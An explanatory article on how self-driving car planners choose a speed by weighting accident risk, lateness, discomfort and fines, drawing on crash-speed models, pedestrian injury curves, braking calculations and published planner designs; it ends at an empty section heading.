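# How self-driving cars choose their speed: weighing accidents, lateness, discomfort and fines, and who sets the weights

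## What a self-driving car trades when it picks a speed

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. A part of that software called the planner chooses where the car will go over the next few seconds, and how fast. Driving faster shortens the trip, but it also makes crashes more likely and more harmful, and it can make the ride rougher or lead to a speeding fine.

Suppose a robotaxi is carrying one passenger along a city street at the speed limit of 50 km/h, and could slow to 40 or speed up to 55. Slowing to 40 would add 18 seconds to each kilometre, while speeding up to 55 would save around six and a half. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb has more at stake than the passenger. A car's energy of motion grows with the square of its speed, so it carries 36% less at 40 than at 50, and 21% more at 55. *Why autonomous vehicles need speed limit*, a guest column in Automotive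 News Europe, puts the speed above which pedestrian injuries climb quickly at about 20 km/h, and all three options would be well above that. The company running the taxi risks a fine at 55 and completes fewer trips a day at 40.

*Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) gives other everyday cases where the safer choice takes longer: merging onto a highway, crossing a crosswalk with a poor view, and driving round the block to avoid a left turn. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argued that such small decisions deserve the attention usually given to the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a vehicle must kill one person or another. Each choice about how much room to leave a pedestrian, or how closely to follow the car ahead, carries only a slight chance of a crash. But once a maker writes one answer into the software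 of many cars, even a slight imbalance in that answer leads to a corresponding number of real crashes.

### From sensors to a speed

A planner works in a loop, often ten times a second. Cameras, radar and laser scanners detect the street's lanes, parked vans and cyclists. The software predicts where everything that moves will be a few seconds later. The planner then proposes several speed plans, each a sequence of speeds the car could drive along its path over the next seconds. It scores each plan, and the car follows the one with the best score until the loop repeats.

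*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple planner, a version of which won that year's nuPlan challenge, a contest in a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. The simulator handles perception. For prediction, the planner assumes that every other road user keeps a constant velocity. It considers driving at 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the speed limit, and pairs each speed with three positions (the centre of the lane and a metre to either side), which makes fifteen plans. It simulates four seconds of each plan, scores it on how well it follows traffic rules, how much progress it makes and how comfortable it is, and picks the plan with the highest score. If that plan would hit something within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop instead.

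There are five speeds because Dauner and colleagues found that any single target speed gave either aggressive driving or too little progress. On the 50 km/h street the candidates would be 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The car compares the scores for 40 and 50 but never scores 55, because whoever wrote the list of candidates had already ruled it out.

The scoring step uses a cost function, a formula that adds up the things to be avoided, each multiplied by a number called its weight. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest total. Some planners maximise a score instead, which is equivalent but with the sign reversed.

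### Two meanings of "risk"

The cost function is made up mostly of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of the word, two of which matter here. Risk can be the probability of an unwanted event, as when someone says a smoker's risk of a shortened life is about 50%. It can also be an expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity. In Goodall's example, a reactor has a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, so the expectation value is one death.

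Suppose a car were exactly as likely to hit a pedestrian at 55 km/h as at 40. The risk would be the same at both speeds if "risk" means the probability of a collision, but higher at 55 if it also accounts for severity, because the impact would do more damage. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) objects to planners that limit only how often a plan may turn out unsafe, since a count of violations ignores how bad each one would be. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as expected collision severity, and points out that if severity is constant, only the probability needs to be estimated. From here on, "risk" by itself means a probability, and "expected harm" means probability times severity.

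### The weighted sum

Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, names four risks that matter to the user of a self-driving car: having an accident, arriving late, having an uncomfortable ride and getting a fine. Write $r_i$ for the probability of each, given the car's speed and what its sensors report, and $w_i$ for its weight. The cost of driving at that speed is

$$L = \sum_i w_i r_i = w_{\text{accident}}\, r_{\text{accident}} + w_{\text{late}}\, r_{\text{late}} + w_{\text{discomfort}}\, r_{\text{discomfort}} + w_{\text{fine}}\, r_{\text{fine}}$$

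For a whole trip, Bontempi adds the same sum across all time steps. Speeding up from 50 to 55 raises the accident and fine terms and lowers the lateness term. The best speed has the lowest total, and finding it requires actual weights and estimates of each risk.

Since each $r_i$ is only a probability, severity has to go into the weight. That causes trouble for accidents, because one accident weight would price a scraped bumper and a death alike. A designer can split "accident" into several events with a weight each, or can put expected harm in place of the probability. A Google patent that Goodall reproduces takes the first route. In the patent's example, a car waits behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and could move into the left lane to see better. These are the costs of moving:

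| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| A large truck hits it | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Losing the camera's present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Losing another sensor's present view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
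| Interfering with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The magnitudes act as weights. Hitting a pedestrian counts 2,000 times as much as interfering with the turn. But interfering with the turn adds 50 points to the total, compared with 6.5 for all four kinds of crash together, because the interference is certain and the crashes are unlikely. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples and may differ from those in a working system.

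The absolute size of the weights has no effect on the choice. Multiply all of them by the same positive number $k$ and the cost of every plan becomes

$$\sum_i (k w_i) r_i = k \sum_i w_i r_i = kL$$

Multiplying every weight by $k$ multiplies the cost of every speed by $k$, so if 40 km/h had a lower cost than 50 km/h before, it still does. An accident weight of 100,000 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other weights. With a lateness weight of 10, it gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1, the same as weights of 10,000 and 1. Four weights have only three independent ratios, which determine the speed together with the risks.

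Published planners fill in the formula in different ways. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) adds together terms for risk, comfort and mobility. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 0.3 for exceeding the speed limit and 1.2 for driving off the road. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* squares the gap between the car's speed and the limit, so one term covers both lateness and speeding. On the 50 km/h street, this term's penalty is 100 at 40 km/h, where the gap is 10, but only 25 at 55 km/h, where the gap is 5. Breaking the limit therefore gets a quarter of the penalty for driving at 40. Probably no one would defend this ratio if asked about it directly, but it follows from the formula. Other designs don't use a plain sum. *Mosaic* (2026), for example,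 multiplies the score by a safety gate that falls to zero for an unsafe plan.

People can write down a weight without thinking through what it implies. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions, which are cost functions with the sign reversed, from published research on learned driving. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the driving satisfied them. For nine of the functions, Knox and colleagues could compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway with leaving the car parked, and seven scored the crash higher. They also calculated how often a car could crash before each function would score staying parked higher. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17. These functions are poor evidence about cars on the road,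 because they came from research papers, one of them about a racing game, but they show that written weights can imply choices far from anything their writers would endorse.

### Weights nobody wrote down

Many newer planners are neural networks that contain no such formula. Engineers train some of them to copy recorded human driving and others by reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in simulation and a reward function scores the result. (Engineers also call a network's internal parameters "weights", but none of them stands for lateness or crashes.) Either way, the output includes a speed, so the network makes the same kind of trade as a formula. If it keeps the taxi at 50 km/h past a row of parked vans where 40 was possible, it saves 18 seconds per kilometre but adds some chance of a crash.

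Bontempi assumes that every automatic driver minimises a cost function, whether or not anyone wrote one. If so, an observer can infer the weights from the driving by finding those that would make it the best choice. The assumption can fail, because a network may drive aggressively on one street and cautiously on the next for reasons unrelated to the risks. No single set of weights then fits all of its driving.

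Even when engineers do write the reward, changing a weight may not change the driving proportionally. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes reward weights as an input, so changing them changes how it drives. In simulations of 1,000 crowded traffic scenes, lowering the collision weight from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate of at-fault crashes from 3.7% to 4.9% and the average speed by 0.21 metres per second, less than 1 km/h. These effects are small for a tenfold cut, perhaps partly because the collision penalty also includes 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. At the network's average of about 9 metres per second, the full penalty fell only from 3.9 to 1.2.

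The comfort weight affected the car's speed more than the collision weight did. When the team set the comfort weight to zero, the average speed rose by 0.84 metres per second, or 3 km/h, and violations of the comfort limits rose from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive.

Leaving a harm out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a network whose reward covered only avoiding collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal. In one test on the crowded scenes, it reached the goal 80% of the time, caused a crash in 4.0% of scenes and scored 28 out of 100 for comfort. The 2023 planner with the fifteen proposals reached the goal 25% of the time, caused a crash in 1.7% of scenes and scored 91 for comfort. This planner cannot change lanes, so the difference in weights does not explain the whole gap in arrivals.

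*Driving is a Game* (2025), however, reports that varying its reward weights changed performance only slightly, while removing whole terms noticeably worsened it. But a benchmark score is itself a weighted combination of safety, progress and comfort, so two cars can get similar scores with different mixtures of the three.

Companies combine learned planners with separate checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model trained for safe, comfortable and compliant driving, and a separate onboard layer that verifies the model's paths. In a later post, Waymo (2026) said it rejected using a single network to turn camera pixels into steering commands because people cannot easily see how such a network reaches its decisions. A Waymo vice president said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors increasingly rely on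 such networks, so Waymo has a commercial interest in arguing against them. A checking layer can reject dangerous paths, but it does not necessarily show how the model weighs a few seconds against a slightly higher chance of a crash when choosing among the paths that pass.

### Who is driving, and who bears the result

With driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, the software does most of the driving while a human supervises and stays legally responsible. The supervisor must watch the road vigilantly, and the University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* asks whether the average person can reasonably do that. An attentive supervisor can brake or accelerate, replacing the software's trade with their own. A driverless car has no human responsible for the driving while it operates. Its passenger may be asleep, and the car drives at the speed the planner chooses.

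Several parties have a stake in the car's speed. The maker designs or trains the planner, and according to Tolksdorf and colleagues, balancing safety against travel efficiency currently falls mainly to the designer. The operator runs one or more cars and loses money on slow trips. The passenger saves time on a faster trip but shares the danger with other road users, including pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, who save no time. The regulator sets the speed limit and the conditions under which self-driving cars may use the road. One person or company can fill two of these roles. Waymo both develops its driving software and runs a taxi service with it, and the owner of a car with driver assistance is both operator and occupant. Knox and colleagues also count nearby residents and society at large as stakeholders.

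Accidents harm some of these parties more than others. In a collision between a car and a cyclist, the cyclist comes off far worse. Tolksdorf and colleagues compared two planners in 683 simulated traffic scenarios. One minimised expected harm to the car alone, and the other minimised the average expected harm across the car and all other road users. With the second planner, expected harm rose by 7.5 to 8.7% for the car and fell by 8.4 to 22.3% for each other road user, depending on how well the others could predict the car's movements, which the researchers set by hand. Even the accident term in the cost function therefore includes a relative weight for harm to people inside the car and harm to people outside it.

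## Estimating how each risk changes with speed

To compute the weighted sum, the planner needs the probabilities of an accident, lateness, discomfort and a fine at each speed it considers. Researchers have studied how speed affects accident risk for decades, almost always with human drivers. The other three probabilities depend more on the particular trip, and the planner can estimate them mostly from arithmetic and a few assumptions.

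### Crashes and the speed of traffic

The best-known formula is the power model of the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson. If the average speed of traffic on a road changes from $V_0$ to $V_1$, the number of crashes changes from $Y_0$ to

$$Y_1 = Y_0 \left(\frac{V_1}{V_0}\right)^a$$

Nilsson set the exponent $a$ at 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 2 for all crashes with injuries. An exponent of 2 means that the number of crashes is proportional to a car's kinetic energy. Fatal crashes rise faster because higher speed makes crashes both more likely to happen and more likely to kill someone.

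Cars have become much safer since Nilsson first worked on the model, so speed might by now matter less. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, checked this with studies from 13 countries that used data from after 2000. In each study the authorities had changed a speed limit or its enforcement, and someone had measured both speeds and casualties before and after. Elvik and colleagues left out speed humps, because a hump may prevent crashes in other ways than by slowing traffic. Their best estimates of the exponent were 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. The second is almost double what an earlier review had found. (The 5.5 is not directly comparable with Nilsson's 4, since it counts people killed and one crash can kill several.)

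They also fitted a newer formula, the exponential model:

$$Y_1 = Y_0\, e^{\,b\,(V_1 - V_0)}$$

In the exponential model, the effect depends on the difference between the two speeds, whereas in the power model it depends on their ratio. Under the power model, slowing from 30 to 20 km/h therefore prevents the same share of deaths as slowing from 90 to 60. Under the exponential model, with Elvik and colleagues' estimate of 0.08 for $b$, the first change prevents 55% of deaths and the second 91%. For injury crashes, they estimate $b$ at 0.06.

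If all the traffic on the robotaxi's street slowed from 50 km/h to 40, or sped up to 55, the formulas would predict these changes:

| Formula | 50 to 40 km/h | 50 to 55 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes, exponent 4 | −59% | +46% |
| Deaths, exponent 5.5 | −71% | +69% |
| Deaths, exponential, 0.08 | −55% | +49% |
| Injury crashes, exponent 2 | −36% | +21% |
| Injury crashes, exponent 3.9 | −58% | +45% |
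| Injury crashes, exponential, 0.06 | −45% | +35% |

Both models fit the pooled data very closely, so their fit doesn't show whether slowing to 40 km/h would prevent 71% of deaths or 55%. The data are also sparse. Elvik and colleagues had only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes. When they linked all the estimates for deaths into one curve, slowing from 125 to 95 km/h almost eliminated deaths. They considered this implausible, so they put more trust in the results for roads where traffic initially travelled at 95 km/h or less.

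Near the taxi's own speed, individual studies give very different exponents. British studies of speed cameras imply an exponent of about 1.5 for injury crashes, and a Canadian study of streets where the limit fell from 50 to 40 km/h implies 10.3. Taken literally, these exponents mean that slowing from 50 to 40 km/h would prevent 28% of injury crashes by the first estimate and 90% by the second. Some of the disagreement in this literature arises because researchers define both "speed" and "collision risk" in different ways, as ETSC's *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* (2019) explains.

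Several later checks also suggest caution in applying these models to city streets. Ambros and Kieć (2025), in *Are the speed-crash models applicable for low speeds?*, found that the exponential model's predictions were significantly related to real changes in crashes at particular sites in only about half of the categories of speed measure they tested. *Exploring the heterogeneity in impacts of 30 km/h speed interventions*, a meta-analysis, found that such measures lowered speeds by 4.68 km/h on average and injuries by 18%. That is between the falls in injury crashes that the exponential model would predict with a coefficient of 0.06 (24%) and with the older coefficient of 0.034 (15%). Elvik (2009), in *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, had already used 526 estimates to show that effects were smaller in urban areas than in rural ones. Fondzenyuy and colleagues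 (2025) found no conclusive evidence that either model applies in low- and middle-income countries.

A planner controls only one car and cannot change the average speed of traffic, so it needs to know how risk changes with an individual car's speed. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars that had crashed with those of other cars at the same places. The curve for individual drivers had the same shape as the curve for traffic as a whole, and was perhaps slightly flatter. But these studies did not control for who was driving. If reckless people drive faster and also crash more for other reasons, those reasons account for some of the extra risk at high speed. When a planner speeds up from 50 to 55, its driving does not otherwise become more reckless, so the Australian curve may overstate the effect of its choice.

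### What an impact does to a pedestrian

The speed-crash models combine the chance of a collision with its consequences. Researchers who study pedestrian injuries separate the two by estimating how likely a pedestrian is to die or be seriously injured if a car hits them at a given speed. They usually define "serious" as a score of at least 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable).

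*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies of the risk of death, covering about 36,000 pedestrians. The odds of death rose by 11% with each extra km/h of impact speed. The risk of death reached 5% at 30 km/h, 10% at 37, 50% at 59 and 90% at 80.

A newer American curve gives much lower risks. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes, most from 2015 to 2022. They estimated that the risk of death is 10% at 50 km/h, 25% at 59 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h. Their estimate at 59 km/h is half that of the pooled curve.

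The most likely reason is that investigators record a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones, which makes every speed look deadlier than it is. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this by weighting each crash so that the mix of injuries matched national figures. Only five of the 20 studies in Hussain and colleagues' full meta-analysis, which also covered non-fatal injuries, made a similar correction. Hussain and colleagues cite a review that estimated the risk of death at 60 km/h at about 20%, compared with 80 to 90% in the uncorrected studies it covered. They also found signs of publication bias in their own sample. For deaths, the corrected curve is more trustworthy, even though it is based on far fewer crashes.

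Serious injuries begin at much lower speeds. Monfort and Mueller found a 10% risk at 24 km/h and a 50% risk at 49 km/h. Road safety researchers often treat the 10% point as the highest "safe" impact speed, but they disagree about where it is. The studies reviewed in the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) put it between 20 and 29 km/h. *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, a study by Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues on Waymo's website, puts it at 34 km/h. The estimate depends on the country's vehicles and on which crashes a study includes. A study of only crashes with an injury will find a higher risk at low speeds than a study of every collision, because many slow collisions hurt nobody.

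Injury risk also depends on the height of the car's bonnet. Monfort and Mueller estimated that a pedestrian hit at 56 km/h has a 52% risk of serious injury if the bonnet is as high as a typical passenger car's, and a 91% risk if it is as high as a typical pickup truck's. At 24 km/h the difference was about one percentage point. Robotaxis with different bonnet heights should therefore use different injury curves, even if their software is otherwise identical. Monfort and Mueller excluded pedestrians under 16 because vehicle height affects shorter people differently, so their curve does not cover a child running out from between parked cars.

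### From driving speed to impact speed

A car usually has some chance to brake before it hits anyone, so impact speed is not the same as driving speed. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of the taxi. The car takes 0.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, and then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If it was driving at speed $v$, in metres per second, it needs this distance to stop:

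$$d = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7}$$

At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the car covers 5.6 m before the brakes act and 8.8 m while braking. It stops after 14.4 m, with about 60 cm to spare.

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, it covers 6.9 m before the brakes act, which leaves 8.1 m. Its speed when it reaches the pedestrian is

$$\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 8.1} \approx 9 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 32 km/h. At 55 km/h the same calculation gives an impact at 41 km/h.

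The car can stop in time from speeds up to 41 km/h. At 50 km/h, the impact speed is 32 km/h, because the car covers more of the 15 m before the brakes act and has more energy to lose in the distance left.

Monfort and Mueller's formulas give the risk of injury at a given impact speed. At 32 km/h, for an average adult and vehicle in their sample, the risk is about 19% for a serious or fatal injury and 1% for death. Hussain and colleagues' curve puts the risk of death at about 6%. For a 75-year-old, the risk of serious injury rises to around 38%. At 41 km/h, the impact speed of the car that had been driving at 55 km/h, an average adult's risk of serious injury is about 35%. A car that had been driving at 40 km/h would not hit the pedestrian.

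These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a wet road reduces the braking to 5 m/s², the car travelling at 40 km/h hits the pedestrian at 19 km/h. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, which would not be unusual for a surprised human, the car travels 16.7 m before it begins to brake, so it hits the pedestrian at the full 40 km/h. The half-second delay assumed here is plausible for good equipment. The Road Safety Foundation cites calculations for automatic emergency braking that assume 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage and another 0.5 to reach full force, which is roughly equivalent to a half-second delay followed by full braking.

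Actual systems often do worse than the example. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash*, Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) found a large gap between the expected and the real performance of emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists, and the results varied with the light. They concluded that current systems are not effective enough to protect people at today's speed limits. Those systems are in ordinary cars, and a robotaxi with more sensors may do better. But the half-second in the example assumes that the car recognises the pedestrian at once, which blocked views and false alarms can prevent.

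The example also exaggerates the difference between 40 and 50 km/h, because it picks a distance at which one car just stops and the other does not. Suppose instead that a pedestrian is equally likely to step out at any distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h hits at full speed anyone who steps out within 6.9 m, hits at a reduced speed anyone between 6.9 and 20.7 m away, and stops in time for anyone farther off. Averaging Monfort and Mueller's serious-injury curve over these distances gives 57% fewer serious injuries at 40 km/h than at 50, and 40% more at 55 than at 50. In the power model, these changes correspond to an exponent of roughly 3.5 to 3.8, between Nilsson's figures for serious and fatal crashes. A simple model of braking combined with an injury curve therefore gives a relationship about as steep as the one in the crash statistics.

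### Estimating the risk of the next few seconds

Crash statistics describe an average street over a year. A planner has to score the next few seconds on this one, so many planners compute the collision risk from the predicted movements of nearby road users. Puphal, Probst and colleagues (2023), in *Comfortable Priority Handling with Predictive Velocity Optimization for Intersection Crossings*, describe how a planner from Honda's research institute does it. The planner treats a crash as a random event whose rate $\lambda_j$ rises as the predicted positions of its own car and another car $j$ come closer together, with an allowance for uncertainty that grows the further ahead it looks. A similar rate, $\lambda_{\text{curve}}$, covers losing control in a bend. The expected harm of a speed plan is then

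$$R = \int_0^{\infty} \Big( \sum_j \lambda_j D_j + \lambda_{\text{curve}} D_{\text{curve}} \Big)\, S \; ds$$

where $s$ is the time ahead, $D$ is the damage if the event happens at that moment, and $S$ is the probability that no earlier event has already interrupted the plan. The factor $S$ keeps the planner from counting a crash at six seconds in full if it has probably already crashed at three.

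For damage, Puphal and colleagues use the energy of the collision plus a constant:

$$D_j = D_0 + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_1 m_j}{m_1 + m_j}\,\lvert v_j - v_1 \rvert^2$$

This is reasonable for collisions between cars, which is what they tested, but it would be a poor choice for pedestrians. When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary car of the same mass, the mass term is 750 kg, but when it hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the term is only 71 kg. Apart from the constant, hitting the pedestrian would count as about a tenth as bad as hitting the stationary car at the same speed. A planner for streets with pedestrians needs an injury curve here.

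### Why human crash records may not fit

Drivers in the crash records often braked late or not at all. In one set of German data that the Road Safety Foundation reviews, cars slowed by an average of only 6 km/h before hitting a pedestrian, compared with 18 km/h in the stopping example. An automated car that reliably reacts in half a second should have fewer collisions than a human driver travelling at the same speed, and its collisions should happen at lower speeds.

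The slope of the curve matters more to the choice between 40 and 50 km/h, but how it changes is less clear. Elvik and colleagues suspect that better equipment makes it steeper. An old car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, while a modern one with stability control and strong brakes can avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55. They point to the higher exponents in recent urban studies, though they caution against concluding much from so few studies. The averaged stopping example gives only weak support. Lengthening the delay from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds roughly doubles the number of serious injuries at 50 km/h, but slowing to 40 still prevents 54% of them, compared with 57% at the shorter delay. If this example is representative, a maker could rely on the slope of the human curve more than on its level.

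Automated cars differ from human drivers in more than braking. They do not drink or fall asleep, but they make mistakes that people rarely make, such as failing to recognise an object in plain view. Nobody knows whether the danger of those mistakes increases with speed at the same rate as the danger of human ones.

Deaths are too rare for automated cars' own crash records to show how risk changes with speed. Suppose people die at a rate of one per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about $3/n$, so it would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than that. Comparing two speeds takes far more driving. If driving at 55 km/h causes 46% more deaths than driving at 50, the difference would reach the usual level of statistical significance only after about 45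 deaths at 50 and 66 at 55, which would take about 4.5 billion miles at each speed.

Less serious events are more common, and makers count them. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting European approval of its driver assistance system, FSD (Supervised), reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with the system in 2025. Depending on the type of road, the rate of major collisions was 40 to 69% lower than for Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features switched on. Tesla says these fleet studies do not control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting or how difficult the situation was. Drivers decide when to switch the system on, so they may have used it more in easy conditions. Tesla describes the results as associations rather than proof of cause. A human was also supervising throughout, so the figures measure the driver and the software together.

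Tesla also had test drivers cover over 793,000 miles in eight European countries, and attributes no collisions there to the system's performance. The rate of such collisions could still be as high as one every 264,000 miles by the $3/n$ rule, and the data provide almost no information about deaths.

Tesla's studies have a more basic limitation for choosing a speed, because they separate results by road type, who was driving and period, but not by the car's speed on a given road. Even with perfect controls, they would show how safe the system is at the speeds it chooses, but not how much safer it would be 10 km/h slower.

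### Arriving late

Estimating lateness starts with travel time, which is distance divided by speed. A 10 km trip takes 20 minutes at 30 km/h, 15 at 40, 12 at 50 and 10 at 60. Each extra 10 km/h saves less time, first five minutes, then three, then two. In a city the savings are smaller still, because driving faster does not shorten the wait at a red light.

Puphal and colleagues' planner does not account for this shrinking gain. One term in its score rewards speed itself, so going from 50 to 60 raises that term as much as going from 40 to 50, although it saves a third less time over the same trip. The planner relies on a second term, based on the gap between the car's speed and a desired speed, to avoid always favoring a higher speed.

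Travel time is still not a probability of being late, which is what Bontempi's formula asks for. For that, the planner needs a deadline and an estimate of how much traffic varies. Let the trip take the driving time $d/v$ plus a random delay from lights and queues, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the delays follow a normal distribution, the probability of arriving after a deadline $D$ is

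$$r_{\text{late}} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{D - d/v - m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a trip of 10 km and delays that average 3 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, the chance of being late is:

| Speed | Driving time | Deadline in 12 min | Deadline in 17 min | Deadline in 22 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 15 min | 99.9% | 69% | 2% |
| 50 km/h | 12 min | 93% | 16% | under 0.1% |
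| 55 km/h | 10.9 min | 83% | 6% | under 0.1% |

A passenger with 22 minutes to spare gains almost nothing from going faster. With 17 minutes, the passenger will probably arrive on time at 50 km/h but not at 40. With 12, the passenger will most likely be late at any of the three speeds. Long delays are more common than a normal distribution predicts, because an accident ahead can add half an hour to a trip but nothing can shorten it by that much. Recorded travel times for the route would therefore give a better estimate. The car could also update the estimate on the way. For example, a taxi that has met only green lights has time to slow down for the last few kilometres.

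A deadline changes how much a delay matters. Someone riding home loses a little with every extra minute. Someone catching a train loses nothing by arriving five minutes before it leaves rather than ten, but may lose half an hour by arriving one minute after. Suppose the next train leaves 30 minutes later, and slowing from 50 to 40 km/h adds three minutes to the trip. For a passenger with 17 minutes to spare, slowing down raises the expected wait for the next train by about 16 minutes. For a passenger with 22 minutes to spare, the increase is less than one minute. A planner that gives every minute of delay the same weight treats these cases alike, so it undervalues speed for the first passenger and overvalues it for the second.

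The car usually has no information about deadlines, such as a train the passenger has to catch. Unless the passenger enters one, the planner's best option is probably to count every minute of delay equally. The weights determine how much each minute counts.

### An uncomfortable ride

Passengers feel changes in speed and direction, so a steady 50 km/h on a smooth, straight road is as comfortable as a steady 40. To estimate discomfort, the planner has to track acceleration (including braking and the sideways push in a bend) and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

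In measurements on public transport passengers, the comfortable range for acceleration and braking was very roughly 1 to 1.5 m/s², with jerk below about 3 m/s³. Standing passengers tolerate less than seated ones, and someone who sees the braking coming minds it less than someone looking at a phone. The emergency stop in the pedestrian example, at 7 m/s², is around five times the upper end of the comfortable range. These thresholds are averages over varied people and vehicles, so to estimate the probability that a passenger objects, a designer would have to know what share of passengers object at each level.

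In a bend of radius $r$, the sideways acceleration is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{r}$$

If the designer allows 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration and the bend has a radius of 50 m, the highest speed is $\sqrt{2 \times 50} = 10$ m/s, or 36 km/h. The same bend produces 2.5 m/s² at 40 km/h, 3.9 at 50 and 4.7 at 55. To slow from 50 to 36 km/h at a gentle 1.5 m/s², the car must start braking about 31 m before the bend. The jerk on entering the bend grows even faster, with the cube of the speed, because a faster car reaches a stronger sideways push in less time.

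In its evidence, Tesla counts sideways accelerations of at least 3 m/s², the level it describes as the regulatory threshold. The car would reach that level at 44 km/h in the 50 m bend. Tesla reports 55 to 75% fewer accelerations this strong with FSD (Supervised) than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It still asks for an exemption from the limits on sideways acceleration. The comparison suggests that people driving themselves often accept more than 3 m/s², but a passenger may not be prepared for the push the way a driver turning the wheel is.

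The formula for discomfort also affects how strongly a planner avoids hard braking. In Puphal and colleagues' planner, the comfort penalty is the size of the acceleration times one weight plus the size of the jerk times another, added up over time. Over a complete stop from 50 km/h, the acceleration adds up to the total change in speed, 13.9 m/s, however hard the car brakes. Ignoring the factor $S$, the acceleration term is therefore the same for a violent stop and a gentle one. Only the jerk term is larger for the violent stop, because jerk adds up to twice the peak braking, which is 14 m/s² for a stop that peaks at 7 m/s² and 2 m/s² for one that peaks at 1 m/s². Squaring the acceleration before adding it up would make the acceleration term larger for harder stops too.

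Neither term is a good measure of motion sickness, which builds up over minutes and depends on the rhythm of the movement. Slow movements that repeat around every five seconds are the most sickening. If a taxi in dense traffic drifts 3 km/h above and below its average speed every five seconds, its acceleration peaks at about 1 m/s² and its jerk at about 1.3 m/s³. Both are within the comfortable range, but a passenger who is reading may feel ill after twenty minutes. To account for this, the planner would have to give extra weight to accelerations with this slow rhythm and add them up over the whole trip, although it plans only a few seconds ahead. Driving more slowly helps only if it makes the speed steadier.

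### Getting a fine

The chance of a speeding fine is zero up to the limit and then jumps. The expected fine at speed $v$ is

$$E(v) = p(v)\,F(v)$$

where $p$ is the chance of being caught and $F$ is the amount. In many countries $F$ rises in further steps as the excess grows, and at some point the driver can lose the licence.

Fines often start a little above the posted limit, because police and cameras commonly allow some tolerance. Suppose the taxi has a 1 in 1,000 chance per kilometre of passing a working camera, and the fine is €50. With no tolerance, driving at 55 costs an expected 5 cents per kilometre. If the cameras ignore speeds below 56, it costs nothing, although it is still illegal. This is a reason to account for the law separately from the fine, because if the expected fine is the cost function's only term for speeding, an unenforced limit has no effect on the taxi's speed.

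A large enough step also holds the best speed just below the threshold over a wide range of weights. The accident and lateness terms change gradually, so without the step, a small change in their weights would move the best speed a little. However, a car cannot hold a speed exactly. If it aims for 55 km/h and its actual speed varies around that with a standard deviation of 1 km/h, it will be above 56 km/h about 16% of the time. In the planner's calculation, the vertical step therefore becomes a short, steep slope, and the car has to leave a margin below the threshold.

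Cameras also make the chance of being caught depend on location. A planner with a map of fixed cameras could minimise its expected fine by slowing down for each one and speeding up afterwards, as some human drivers do. Systems that measure the average speed between two points remove that option. Enforcement changes how people drive. At 1,952 British camera sites in Elvik and colleagues' data, the average speed fell from 54.5 to 50.7 km/h and injury crashes fell by 16%. The effect of enforcement on an automated car would depend on whether the maker included the fine in the cost function and on who has to pay it.

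### The four curves side by side

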